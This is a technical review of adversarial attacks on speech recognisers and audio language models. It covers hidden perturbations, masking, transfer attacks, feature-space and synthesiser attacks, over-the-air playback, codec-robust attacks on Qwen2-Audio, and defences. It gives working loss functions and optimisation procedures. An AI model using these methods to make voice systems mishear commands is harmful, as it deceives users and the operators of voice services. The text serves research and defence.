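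The attack succeeded with all ten target phrases tried on each of 100 recordings. The perturbation's peak amplitude was on average 31 decibels (dB) below the recording's, or about 1/35 as large. Each example took about an hour to produce on one graphics processor. Each additional character in the target phrase made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Longer recordings seemed easier to alter, partly because the attacker can silence unwanted sounds and build the phrase from the rest. A perturbation more than 45 dB below the speech was enough to make DeepSpeech transcribe nothing, but making it transcribe classical music as a sentence required a louder one, only 20 dB below the music.

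A second version of the loss reduced the average from −31 to −38 dB. If the system already outputs "ABCX" and the target is "ABCD", only the last letter has to change, but CTC loss also rewards making the "A" more certain. The second version fixes in advance which symbol each frame should produce, and uses this loss for each frame:

max(highest score of any other symbol − score of the target symbol, 0).

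It drops to zero as soon as the target symbol leads, so the attack spends no further effort on that frame. (The paper prints the two scores the wrong way round.)

The quieter examples were reliable only against a greedy decoder, which takes the most probable symbol in each frame. In the two-frame example, a greedy decoder picks the blank twice and outputs an empty transcript, which has a probability of 0.36, although the transcript "a" has a probability of 0.64. A beam-search decoder compares many sequences and can find the more probable transcript. Against a beam-search decoder, the quieter examples often produced transcripts that were close to the target phrase but did not match it exactly.

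### Why a sentence is harder than a label

An attacker has far more wrong outputs to choose from with a speech recogniser than with a ten-class image classifier, which has only nine wrong labels. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) drew two-word targets from the 1,000 most common English words, which allows 999,000 phrases. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) calculates that five words from a vocabulary of 170,000 allow about 10²⁶ phrases.

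The number of possible target phrases matters little to a white-box attacker, who can follow the gradient towards any chosen phrase, but much more to an attacker who has to search by trial and error or rely on a surrogate model.

Context also makes the attack harder. DeepSpeech carries a running state from frame to frame, so a change meant for one letter can affect later ones. Whisper, a widely used open recogniser from OpenAI, writes its transcript one token at a time from a vocabulary of over 50,000, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) points out that speech sounds vary in length, which makes it hard to line up altered audio with an arbitrary phrase. Doing so often takes larger changes that make the speech less natural.

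These complications also prevent the simplest gradient attack from producing a chosen phrase. When Carlini and Wagner tried a single sign step, the loss for the target phrase fell at first as the step grew, but soon levelled off while still far too high to produce the phrase. The same step could still cause untargeted errors.

### Decibels and what people hear

Most later studies report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares energy instead of peaks:

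SNR = 10 · log₁₀(energy of the speech / energy of the perturbation).

At 20 dB, the speech has 100 times the energy of the perturbation. Energy grows with the square of amplitude, so the speech has ten times the amplitude. At 40 dB, the energy ratio is 10,000 and the amplitude ratio is 100.

The SNR is an average over the whole recording, which is one reason it doesn't determine what a person hears. In a ten-second recording with an SNR of 20 dB, a perturbation spread evenly has a hundredth of the speech's average power throughout. If the whole perturbation falls in a half-second pause instead, its power there is 20 times greater, a fifth of the speech's average. A listener would hear a burst of noise where there should be silence, but the SNR would still be 20 dB.

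Carlini and Wagner describe their perturbations as nearly inaudible, and compare their level relative to the speech, −31 dB, to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. But people can hear that background noise whenever the talking stops. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) say in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that listeners can hear these perturbations.

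### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

Masking occurs when a loud sound makes a weaker one inaudible. In frequency masking, the two sounds occur together at nearby frequencies. *Dompteur* (2021) describes temporal masking as occurring when they have the same frequency and are close together in time. Each frequency also has a threshold in quiet, the level below which an average listener hears nothing even without other sounds.

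Qin and colleagues used frequency masking to decide where to put the perturbation:

1. Cut the original recording into short overlapping windows and measure the energy at each frequency.
2. Find the maskers, which are peaks that exceed the threshold in quiet and are the strongest sound in their neighbourhood.
3. Calculate how far each masker hides sounds at nearby frequencies, and combine the results with the threshold in quiet into one masking threshold θ(k) for each frequency k.

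The loss then has two parts:

loss = (loss for the target phrase) + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0),

where p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k. Suppose the thresholds at four frequencies are 50, 45, 20 and 10 dB, and the perturbation's levels are 44, 40, 26 and 4 dB. Only the third exceeds its threshold, by 6 dB, so the average penalty is 1.5. The much stronger component at 44 dB costs nothing because the speech covers it.

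Minimising both parts from the start worked badly, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the masking threshold while it also has to fool the network. Qin and colleagues therefore first found a small perturbation that produced the target phrase, much as Carlini and Wagner had done. They then removed the size limit and added the masking penalty with a small weight α, which they raised when the attack succeeded and lowered when it failed. The attack made Lingvo, a newer recogniser than DeepSpeech, output the chosen full sentence every time, and a listening study supported the claim that the changes were practically inaudible.

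Masking may also help the defender. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) takes its masking model from the MPEG audio standard, and compression formats use such models to discard sounds that listeners can't hear. Compression therefore tends to remove the kind of perturbation that masking hides. This isn't a complete defence, because Carlini and Wagner made examples that survived MP3 compression, though the perturbations were about 15 dB louder, or between five and six times the amplitude.

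### Hidden changes, noisy commands and misheard speech

Researchers use "audio attack" for three rather different results. In one, Carlini and Wagner, like Qin and colleagues, hide a perturbation in an existing recording so that a person hears the original sentence but the machine transcribes a different one.

Earlier researchers built new sounds rather than altering existing recordings. Their "hidden voice commands" from 2016 were noises that a recogniser transcribed as commands but people found unintelligible. Listeners could still tell that something odd was playing. An adversarial example is an altered input that a person would judge the same way as the original, and these sounds don't quite fit that definition because they have no original.

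The newest attacks generate natural-sounding speech that the recogniser mishears, rather than adding quiet noise to a recording. Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is useless for measuring how different this speech sounds from the original. Delaying a pure tone of 1,000 hertz by half a millisecond, for example, turns every peak into a trough. The tone sounds the same, but the difference between the two versions has four times the energy of the original, which gives an SNR of −6 dB. Speech that a machine has taken apart and rebuilt can differ from the original in the same inaudible way. Researchers therefore have to ask listeners to rate the speech, or use automatic scores that predict those ratings.

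### An early search using scores

Taori and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech in 2018 without using its gradients, but they did use the scores it gave each letter in each frame. A service that returns only text would not reveal these scores.

The attack began with a genetic search, which bred altered copies of the recording and kept those with the lowest CTC loss for the target phrase. The search added noise only at high frequencies, where hearing is less sensitive, and altered more samples whenever progress stalled. Once the transcript was within two characters of the target, the attack switched to estimating the gradient. In each round, it estimated it at only 100 randomly chosen samples, because a full estimate for a five-second clip, which has 80,000 samples, would have taken 80,000 queries.

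After at most 3,000 rounds, 35 of 100 recordings produced exactly the chosen two-word phrase. Transcripts differed from their targets by an average of 2.3 characters. Taori and colleagues also report that transcripts were 89.25% similar to the targets, but they divide the number of wrong characters by the length of the original transcript, which was usually longer than the target. Measured against the length of an 11-character target, 2.3 wrong characters give a similarity of only 79%.

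The altered recordings had an average correlation of 94.6% with the originals, compared with the 99.9% that Carlini and Wagner reached with full access. If the added noise is unrelated to the speech, these correlations correspond to SNRs of about 9 dB and 27 dB. The attack showed that a targeted search was possible without gradients, but the recordings were noisier and the recogniser usually did not output the exact target phrase.

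### Transfer between recognisers

Attackers who can't see a recogniser's scores might make the example on a surrogate model, but for years this worked much worse for speech than for images. *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) found that most papers on speech attacks did not test transfer, and those that did mostly reported failure. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites an experiment in which targeted examples failed to transfer even between two recognisers that differed only in their random training seed.

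*Watch What You Pretrain For* suggests that targeted attacks transfer poorly between recognisers because the target is so precise. If each word of a five-word target has an independent 60% chance of coming out right on another recogniser, the whole phrase comes out right only 8% of the time. An untargeted attack with an independent 40% chance of garbling each of five words causes at least one error 92% of the time.

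Some targeted examples do transfer between recognisers. *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that earlier examples had overfitted DeepSpeech. After the researchers made their own examples more robust, five of ten commands transferred to other recognisers at a moderate SNR. The tests included a Microsoft speech service, for which the researchers checked the five most likely transcripts, not just the first.

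Untargeted transfer can be very strong if the surrogate is closely related to the target. Many organisations take a public recogniser, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this secrecy protects them. They computed perturbations with an SNR of at least 27 dB on four public recognisers, then tested them on versions they had trained further for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The perturbations raised the average word error rate (WER) of these private versions from 16.4% to 92.6%, without any queries. Further training on up to 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the weakness.

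A defender can use the attacker's model too, because it is public. Nafez and colleagues generated adversarial examples on the public model and included them in the private model's training, along with examples computed from both models' gradients. They also penalised the private model when its internal representation of an altered recording moved away from the public model's representation of the clean recording. The average WER under attack was 27.8%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary adversarial training. On clean speech it was 18.9%, which is 2.5 percentage points higher than without the protection.

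The defence was weaker against an attacker who knew about it and trained a surrogate in the same way on other data. The word error rate averaged about 43% across the six Polish and Portuguese models in this test, compared with 24% when the attacker used only the public model.

### Changing the features of speech

Perturbations of the waveform transfer less well to a recogniser with different origins or one that has undergone adversarial training. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, suspected that such perturbations exploit details of one model's gradients. Their attack changes a more abstract description of the speech:

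1. A public network, WavLM, converts the recording into a sequence of feature vectors that describe its sounds.
2. The attack adds a perturbation to these vectors, with a total size of at most 10% of the original features.
3. A vocoder, a network that turns features into sound, produces a new recording.
4. Whisper-small, a public version of Whisper, serves as the surrogate and transcribes the recording.
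5. The attack follows the gradient back through Whisper-small and the vocoder to the features, and adjusts them so that the correct transcript becomes less probable.

The loss also penalises jittery features and extra energy at high frequencies, both of which can make the result sound artificial. The attack repeats the procedure 50 times, which takes about ten seconds per recording. It is untargeted, so the attacker can't choose the resulting transcript.

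Liao and colleagues compared it with several older attacks that used the same surrogate. Projected gradient descent and variance tuning, both used in image attacks, change the waveform directly. The muting attack puts a short fixed sound before the speech to make Whisper stop transcribing. The table gives the WER of Whisper-small on English speech without a defence, with adversarial training (the average of four kinds), and with two methods that process the recording first. AudioPure cleans it with a generative model, and WaveGuard transforms it.

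| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | AudioPure | WaveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 5.8% | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 61.1% | 9.1% | 8.4% | 15.5% |
| Variance tuning | 78.8% | 33.7% | 42.4% | 55.4% |
| Muting | 99.5% | 6.0% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| Feature attack | 75.4% | 69.9% | 70.9% | 57.0% |

The feature attack was not the strongest on the undefended surrogate, but it was almost as effective after Whisper-small was adversarially trained. That training used perturbations of the waveform, so it probably prepared the model for a different kind of change from the one this attack makes. With WaveGuard, the feature attack's lead over variance tuning nearly disappeared.

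The same recordings raised the WER of Whisper-large to 52.96%. The WER reached 39.80% on HuBERT and 42.12% on Wav2Vec2, which have a different architecture. On average, the feature attack's WER in the transfer tests was 26.6 percentage points higher than the strongest older attack's. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of the loss that attacks the recogniser, the WER was only 6.6%, so the vocoder itself was not responsible for the errors.

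The comparison with projected gradient descent may make the new feature attack look somewhat better than it is. Liao and colleagues chose each attack's settings by its success on the surrogate, subject to a minimum sound quality. For projected gradient descent, they chose the largest perturbation they tried, and its sound quality was still well above the minimum, so a larger one might have worked better. But the feature attack also scored better than projected gradient descent on all three automatic measures of sound quality.

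Ten volunteers compared altered and original recordings and judged 86% of the pairs to be indistinguishable. When they transcribed the altered recordings, their word error rate was 5.47%. This is strong evidence that the words remained clear to people and that the recognisers were wrong.

Liao and colleagues also played 100 utterances from three speakers through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded them with smartphones. The WER was 7.45% for the clean recordings and 78.23% for the altered ones, so playback alone does not explain the errors. They don't say which recogniser transcribed these recordings. If it was the surrogate, the test shows that the attack can work after playback, but not that it can do so against a different recogniser. They call it a preliminary test, with few speakers, devices and acoustic conditions.

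### Searching inside a speech synthesiser

GATAS, the method of Wilbrand Peña and colleagues, uses only the recogniser's transcripts, so it needs neither a surrogate nor scores. It starts from a written sentence and a speech synthesiser rather than altering an existing recording. The synthesiser represents each phoneme (a single speech sound, such as the "p" in "pound") by a list of 512 numbers.

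Searching all these numbers would be impractical, so GATAS draws one random list for each phoneme and varies only how much of it to mix in:

new list = (1 − κ) · original list + κ · random list,

with κ between 0 and 1. A sentence with 30 phonemes then has 30 numbers to search instead of 15,360. The synthesiser turns each mixture into speech, with the rhythm and voice unchanged.

An evolutionary search keeps 100 mixtures at a time and selects for transcripts that share few content words with the original sentence and for sound close to the unaltered synthetic speech. It stops after 100 generations (10,000 queries), or earlier if at least half the content words have changed and the sound passes a quality threshold.

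Wilbrand Peña and colleagues tested GATAS on 100 sentences with Whisper-tiny, the smallest model in the Whisper family. They report a success rate of 98% and an average of 5,067 queries. For example, the model transcribed "a pound of sugar" as "a town of Shubber" and "season for hikes" as "Caesar for Heiks".

The 98% includes any change in the transcript, even if the search never reached its two thresholds. By that measure, the three other attacks in the comparison did slightly better, at 99% to 100%. One of them mixed random noise into the waveform but used the same search algorithm and goals, so it is a good test of what the synthesiser contributes. It needed more queries, 7,039 on average, and listeners rated its sound quality at 1.24 out of 5, compared with 3.73 for a white-box gradient attack, 4.81 for GATAS and 4.92 for unaltered synthetic speech.

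GATAS also changed the transcripts less than the other attacks did. On a scale measuring how much the meaning differed, its transcripts averaged 0.44 and the white-box attack's averaged 0.87. Wilbrand Peña and colleagues count the lower figure as an advantage because they want controlled changes, but an attacker who wants to make a transcript useless would prefer the higher one.

A more serious problem is that the recogniser may not always have been wrong. GATAS changes how individual phonemes sound, so the synthesiser might have said something closer to "town" than to "pound". The ten listeners rated how clear the sound was and how coherent the speech seemed, but they did not write down the words. Their coherence ratings were nearly as high for GATAS (3.86) as for unaltered speech (4.01), which makes widespread garbling unlikely, but a sentence with one changed word can still sound coherent.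 The same doubt applies to word-swap attacks on text. The transcripts that Liao and colleagues collected from their volunteers are much better evidence of whether a recogniser was wrong.

GATAS is also untargeted, and it was tested on only one synthetic voice and Whisper-tiny, which gives little evidence of how well it would work on other voices or recognisers. It is more convincing as a way for developers to find weak spots in their own recognisers, which is the use Wilbrand Peña and colleagues propose.

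### What is unknown about commercial services

Neither attack has a published result on a commercial transcription service. Liao and colleagues list such services among the systems that still need testing, and Nafez and colleagues trained their private models themselves.

Researchers can't always get permission for the tests that would fill such gaps. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to test attacks on commercial speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking rather than what they say. By early 2025, Microsoft and Amazon had restricted academic testing of these services. The researchers then approached two smaller vendors, in June 2025 and January 2026, but couldn't get approval from either. Transcription services may have different rules, so researchers may still be able to test them.

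Hwang and colleagues expect their results to carry over because commercial systems probably use similar networks. For transcription, how well an attack carries over depends largely on how similar the networks are. If a service is a further-trained version of a public recogniser, the closest evidence is the average WER of 92.6% that Nafez and colleagues measured on undefended models. If the provider built its own model, the 40% to 53% that Liao and colleagues found on recognisers other than their surrogate is a better guide. Even that range could be too high or too low, because providers may filter or compress the sound before transcribing it and can replace the model at any time without notice.

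## Playing the altered speech through the air

Playing an adversarial recording aloud adds obstacles that an attack on a file doesn't face. *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) lists three: the limited frequency range of loudspeakers and microphones, echoes, and background noise. Timing is a fourth, because the attacker doesn't know exactly when the recogniser will start listening.

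### From the file to the recogniser

If x′ = x + δ is the altered recording, the recogniser receives approximately

y(n) = (x′ ∗ s ∗ h ∗ m)(n − τ) + w(n).

Here s is the loudspeaker's response, h the room impulse response, m the microphone's response, w the background noise and τ the unknown delay. The room impulse response is what the microphone would pick up if the loudspeaker played a single click: the click itself, followed by its echoes. The star stands for convolution, which replaces each sample with a weighted sum of that sample and earlier ones:

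(x′ ∗ h)(n) = h(0)·x′(n) + h(1)·x′(n − 1) + h(2)·x′(n − 2) + …

Suppose the room adds a single echo at half strength, 5 milliseconds after the direct sound. At 16,000 samples per second, h(0) is 1, h(80) is 0.5 and all other values are 0. The echo has travelled about 1.7 metres further than the direct sound.

A 100 Hz tone completes a cycle every 10 milliseconds, so an echo that arrives 5 milliseconds late at half strength is half a cycle behind the direct sound. The echo's peaks meet the direct sound's troughs, and the tone reaches the microphone at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 of its direct strength. A 200 Hz tone completes a cycle every 5 milliseconds, so its echo arrives exactly one cycle late and adds to the direct sound, giving 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Two components of a perturbation that were equally strong in the file now differ by a factor of three. If the microphone moves and the delay becomes 2.5 milliseconds,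 the echo instead halves the 200 Hz component and strengthens the 100 Hz component by about 12%.

A real room adds thousands of echoes, which disrupt a perturbation much more than they disrupt ordinary speech. In the simulated rooms that Qin and colleagues used, the word error rate (WER) of the recogniser Lingvo on unaltered speech rose from 4.5% to 15.4%, while the success rate of their hidden perturbations fell from 100% to zero.

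Timing matters because recognisers cut sound into short windows, which in DeepSpeech start every 20 milliseconds. If the recording starts 7 milliseconds late, every sound falls at a different place in its window, and a perturbation tuned to one alignment may fail at another.

### Optimising over many rooms

An attacker who doesn't know the room can look for a perturbation that works on average across many possible rooms:

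minimise the average, over h, w and τ, of Loss(y, t),

where t is the target transcript and the perturbation stays within a size limit. The idea comes from work on images, which produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. For sound, the attacker draws an impulse response at random, applies it to the current recording and computes the loss on the result. Convolution is only a weighted sum, so the gradient passes back through it to the samples of the file. The attacker then takes a small step and draws another room.

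This usually requires a stronger perturbation than an attack on a file does. Suppose the recogniser needs to receive a 100 Hz component with a strength of at least 1. A strength of 1 is enough when the recogniser is given the file directly, but with the echo described above, the file needs a strength of 2, twice what a room without echoes would require. Different rooms may also need different changes. If the most useful directions for two rooms are at right angles, a perturbation that moves a distance of 1 along each has a length of 1.41 and twice the energy of a perturbation for one room.

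### Measured rooms and simulated rooms

In 2018, Yakura and Sakuma averaged the loss over impulse responses drawn from a collection of 615 recorded by other researchers. They also added random noise and confined the perturbation to frequencies between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. For each of their six combinations of music clip and target phrase, they found a file that DeepSpeech transcribed exactly as intended in all ten playbacks. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of these files ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, where the perturbation has almost as much energy as the music. When they accepted a success rate of 50% or more, the SNR ranged from 14.6 to 4.2 dB.

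The perfect scores probably overstate the attack's reliability a little. Yakura and Sakuma tested 500 intermediate versions for each combination and reported the quietest one that never failed. The chosen version also had to succeed in ten radio transmissions, but a file that works 90% of the time would still have a 12% chance of passing all 20 tests.

Without the impulse responses, they could still make "hello world" work, but the perturbation needed about two and a half times as much energy as the music. With them, it needed only a ninth to a fifteenth as much energy as the music. Simulating rooms therefore requires a stronger perturbation than attacking a file does, but a much weaker one than relying on random noise for robustness. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something abnormal in the final versions. None heard the target phrase, and at most two of the 25 listeners per clip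 picked it from a list of eight.

In 2019, Qin and colleagues tried to make perturbations that would still work after being played in a room and also be hard to hear, testing only in simulation. They optimised against 1,000 simulated rooms and tested in 100 others, where 63% of attempts produced the full target sentence. Allowing slightly larger perturbations raised this to 65%. They then added their masking penalty, which shapes the perturbation so that louder parts of the speech cover it. They calculated the masking from the recording before playback, which is reasonable because a room changes the speech and the perturbation by about the same factor at each frequency.

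Masking worked for 81% of the robust examples, but success fell to about 50%. With masking, 83% of listeners still heard noise, compared with 100% without it and 6% for unaltered speech. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* also found it hard to optimise for success and robustness in a single step. Creating new simulated rooms during the optimisation worked better than using a fixed set, especially a small one.

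In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) optimised perturbations in simulated box-shaped rooms of random size, then played the altered speech in real rooms. They attacked Kaldi, an open recogniser that combines a neural network with a separate search for the most likely words. They played each example five times in a laboratory with adjustable echoes. Five of 20 examples could produce the exact target transcript when a sound took 0.42 seconds to fade by 60 dB, but none could when it took 0.65 seconds.

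Simulating echoes over 8,192 samples instead of 512 allowed two of 20 attacks to succeed in the more echoing room, but lowered the average SNR from 7.6 to 3.2 dB. When Schönherr and colleagues also restricted the perturbation to sounds that hearing models predict people will miss, two of 20 still succeeded at a reverberation time of 0.42 seconds, although the WER measured against the target rose from 33% to 70%.

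They also moved the equipment to a lecture room, a meeting room and an office. Four of 60 attempts across the three rooms succeeded when the path between loudspeaker and microphone was clear. When the path was blocked, one of 60 succeeded, with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open. These rates are low, but an attacker can prepare many files and keep the best.

In tests by Schönherr and colleagues, generic perturbations had lower error rates than ones tailored to the room, but each kind produced six exact transcripts in 60 attempts on speech, music and birdsong. The attacker apparently doesn't need to know the room. The researchers also conclude that generic perturbations clearly outperform tailored ones, but the evidence for this is weak.

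### What each part of the simulation contributes

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, published a test in March that removed parts of the simulation one at a time. The target was wav2vec 2.0, an open recogniser, and the attacker had full access to it. The attack applied four measures at every step:

- **Masking.** A penalty, with weight λ, discouraged any part of the perturbation that rose above the calculated hearing threshold.
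- **Frequency response.** A filter kept only frequencies between 50 and 8,000 Hz, once for the loudspeaker and once for the microphone.
- **Rooms.** The attack used more than 700 simulated rooms at once and added up their losses. Each was a box containing a smaller box for a sofa, with one wall made of cloth to represent a curtain. The positions of the walls, loudspeaker and microphone varied.
- **Timing.** Random lengths of silence before and after the recording shifted it relative to the recogniser's windows.

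The search began with λ at zero. Whenever the recogniser produced the target transcript in every simulated room, the program raised λ slightly and continued. For each setting, Protopopov then played one finished file ten times through a portable loudspeaker, recorded it with a laptop's built-in microphone, and counted only exact matches to the target as successes. The word error rates below compare the recogniser's output with the target phrase.

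| Simulation | Successes, λ = 0 | WER, λ = 0 | Successes, λ = 0.15 | WER, λ = 0.15 | Hours to compute, λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0 of 10 | 44% | 4 of 10 | 9% | 11.5 |
| No frequency filter | 0 of 10 | 45% | 2 of 10 | 20% | 8.2 |
| No time shifts | 0 of 10 | 83% | 1 of 10 | 24% | 5.0 |
| No room simulation | 0 of 10 | 86% | 0 of 10 | 87% | 1.1 |

The best setting therefore succeeded 40% of the time. The success rate was 0% without room simulation, but it was also 0% in every setting without the masking penalty. The error rates are better evidence that room simulation is necessary, because without it the recognizer transcribed hardly any of the target words, with or without the masking penalty.

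The perturbation remained audible as noise. Protopopov had planned to raise λ to 1 but gave up, because the number of steps grew exponentially and 10,000 of them took just over two days. With all measures in place, the computing time rose from 1 hour at λ = 0 to 11.5 hours at λ = 0.15. If it kept multiplying at that rate, λ = 1 would take more than a thousand years on the same hardware, though this is a crude extrapolation from two points.

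### Why a penalty for noise might help

Masking coincided with a lower error rate in all three settings that included room simulation. Protopopov had expected it to make the attack less reliable, since it limits the perturbation. The masking penalty may have moved energy to frequencies where the speech is strong and the equipment works well.

A simpler possible explanation is that the file for λ = 0.15 had over ten times as much computing time to become robust. With λ = 0, the search stopped as soon as the file worked in every simulated room, whereas the file for λ = 0.15 had to pass that test repeatedly, with new random time shifts at each step. An 11.5-hour search with λ fixed at zero would distinguish between the two explanations, but the study did not include one.

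Ten playbacks also leave a wide margin of error. Four successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 74%, and zero successes in ten are compatible with a rate as high as 31%. The difference between four successes with the frequency filter and two without it could easily be chance. If the penalty had no effect, the four successes in 20 playbacks of the two full-simulation files would all fall on the masked file by chance about 4% of the time.

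More playbacks of the same file would narrow these ranges, but it would still be hard to generalize to other phrases, rooms or devices, because each setting had one file, one loudspeaker and one laptop.

### Noise played to an audio language model

An untargeted attacker needs much less precision. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tried to spoil the transcripts of Qwen2-Audio, an open language model that accepts sound as well as text. One part of this model, the encoder, turns sound into features, and a language model then writes the answer. The attack needs only the encoder's gradients. It looks for a noise that moves the features of speech as far as possible from where they were:

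maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖, with every sample of δ between −ε and ε,

where E is the encoder. At each step, the attack ignores a random half of the features, which stops it from concentrating on a few of them.

Sadasivan and colleagues optimised each noise on 100 four-second clips and tested it on 2,000 clips supplied as files. With the noise amplitude limited to a tenth of full scale, the transcripts differed from the model's transcripts of the clean clips by an average WER of 55%. Random noise of similar strength produced a WER of 21%.

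For the test through the air, they shifted the noise in time, added random noise to it and removed random frequency bands during the optimisation, but didn't simulate rooms. A laptop then played the resulting noise alongside 25 speech recordings while a phone recorded the sound. The model transcribed each recording four times.

The outcome measure was perplexity, which here shows how unsure the model was of its own output. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and 14 means it was about as unsure as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens each time. The average was about 1 for clean speech, 3.0 with random noise and 14.1 with the adversarial noise. Telling the model to ignore background noise lowered the average for adversarial noise only to 12.0.

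In one example, the model transcribed a sentence about Peter crouching in the front seat as "Peter, look at the front of this dino." The test shows that the noise still disturbed the model after playback, but Sadasivan and colleagues give no overall word error rate for the recordings made through the air. Perplexity measures how unsure the model was, not how many words it got wrong. The perplexities also varied enormously, so a few very high values may account for much of the average.

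### Learning what playback does

An attacker can train a network to predict how a recording will sound after playback, instead of calculating the echoes. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), Wang, Lei and colleagues did this for speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person. The attacker only has to raise one similarity score above a threshold, which is easier than controlling every word of a transcript.

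Wang and colleagues trained their replay simulator on 9,000 pairs of original and re-recorded utterances. It can imitate particular combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. To measure the effect of playback, they used three loudspeakers and three phones in a soundproof studio, with the loudspeaker and phone 0.3 metres apart. Their tests therefore cover differences between devices but hardly any echo.

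Playback affected the four verification models differently. Perturbations made with full access to RawNet, which learns its features directly from the waveform, worked every time as files but only 33.5% of the time after playback. Those made with full access to ECAPA, which uses features modelled on human hearing, worked every time both as files and after playback. Perturbations made on the three models other than RawNet fooled RawNet in 79.5% of attempts after playback, more than twice as often as those made on RawNet. Full access can again lead an attack to exploit details too fragile to be useful.

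The simulator raised the white-box success rate on RawNet from 33.5% to 66.9%. For perturbations made on the three models other than the target, it raised the success rate from 57.8% to 75.8% on ECAPA, but by only 1.3 percentage points on RawNet. Part of the improvement may come from stopping the search later. As Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm, the gradient does not pass through the simulator, which supplies the starting recording and determines when the attack stops. The search therefore continues until the perturbation works after simulated playback, whereas an ordinary attack stops once the file works without playback.

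They also released AdvSV 2.0, a dataset of about 630,000 adversarial recordings totaling 800 hours, and used it to test a detector. The detector trains only on genuine speech, learns a region of feature space that contains it, and flags anything outside that region. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, it misses 11.2% of attacks and flags about the same share of genuine recordings. The equivalent figure for an earlier detector is 19.8%. If one recording in 1,000 were an attack, the newer detector would flag about 126 genuine recordings for each attack it caught. Its false alarm rate was 2.6% for audiobooks and 19.9% for speech from online videos.

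It isn't clear that the detector recognises perturbations. About 93% of the recordings in AdvSV 2.0 had gone through a loudspeaker and a phone, but the genuine speech in the test came straight from existing collections. The detector could do well partly by recognising re-recorded sound. Playing unaltered speech through the same equipment would test this.

### What compression removes

Before sound reaches a recogniser, it often passes through a codec, a program that compresses it for storage or transmission. Lossy codecs such as MP3 drop details that listeners are unlikely to notice, so they also remove any perturbation that depends on those details.

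Sadasivan and colleagues tested this on a different sound, built to make Qwen2-Audio output a fixed two-word phrase. The re-recorded version failed every time at all five levels of compression with the neural codec EnCodec. The original file worked half the time at the lightest level and never at the others. Changing the sampling rate by 20% also made the re-recorded version fail every time, though the original file still worked every time. Playback apparently left the attack unable to withstand much further change.

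Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026), in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, show that compression is a much less reliable defence against an attacker who plans for it. They changed EnCodec's internal description of the sound, rather than the waveform, and turned the result back into audio. During the optimisation, they compressed this audio at random levels with Opus, a codec common in internet calls. They compared this attack with an ordinary waveform attack given the same training and an equal SNR of about 5.8 dB. Both attacks had full access to Qwen2-Audio and aimed to make it produce a chosen output.

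| Codec, 64 to 192 kilobits per second | Change to the waveform | Change to EnCodec's description |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 22–26% | 80–88% |
| MP3 | 22–24% | 74–90% |
| AAC | 0% | 2% |

The difference comes from where the attacks put their energy. The waveform attack put 70% of its energy below 4,000 Hz, where the codecs keep the most detail, while the attack on EnCodec's description put 88% there. Within any one frequency band, compression distorted the two perturbations about equally. Even random changes to EnCodec's description put more than 90% of their energy below 4,000 Hz, so the decoder keeps most of their energy in that range. The optimisation then concentrates the energy further, below 400 Hz.

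AAC compression removed nearly all of the attack's effect on this model, but on the newer Qwen2.5-Omni the attack still succeeded 54% to 66% of the time with speech and up to 84% with music. When Roh and colleagues left out training against compression, the success rate fell to zero at 32 kilobits per second and below.

All these tests of the codec attack used audio files. A perturbation concentrated below 400 Hz may work less well when played through the air, because small loudspeakers reproduce low frequencies poorly. An attack on a phone call made from a room would have to survive both playback and the codec.

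### A chosen transcript, inaudibility and survival

Qin and colleagues require a complete attack through the air to produce a chosen transcript, hide the change from listeners, and survive playback in rooms the attacker has not measured. Each requirement makes the others harder to meet. Every word of the transcript must be correct, and the perturbation must be strong enough to survive varied echoes but weak enough at each frequency that listeners do not hear it.

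Qin and colleagues used inaudible perturbations to make a speech recognizer output a transcript they had chosen when it received the audio as a file. Noise was reported by 23% of listeners for the altered speech, compared with 19% for unaltered speech. The same perturbations failed in every simulated room.

**Chosen transcript and survival.** The strongest result is in *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, October 2026), which reported 89.5% success through the air with a short sound played before the speech. The sound was designed to resemble everyday background noise, so people can hear it but may not find it suspicious. Schönherr and colleagues had already shown that exact transcripts are possible in several real rooms, though only a few of their files produced them.

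The evidence that an attack can be both inaudible and effective after playback is less complete. The untargeted attack on speech features by Liao and colleagues was hard to notice in the audio files and still caused many errors after playback. But the playback test used one indoor environment, with a fixed volume and the phone facing the loudspeaker, so it does not show that the attack works in different rooms.

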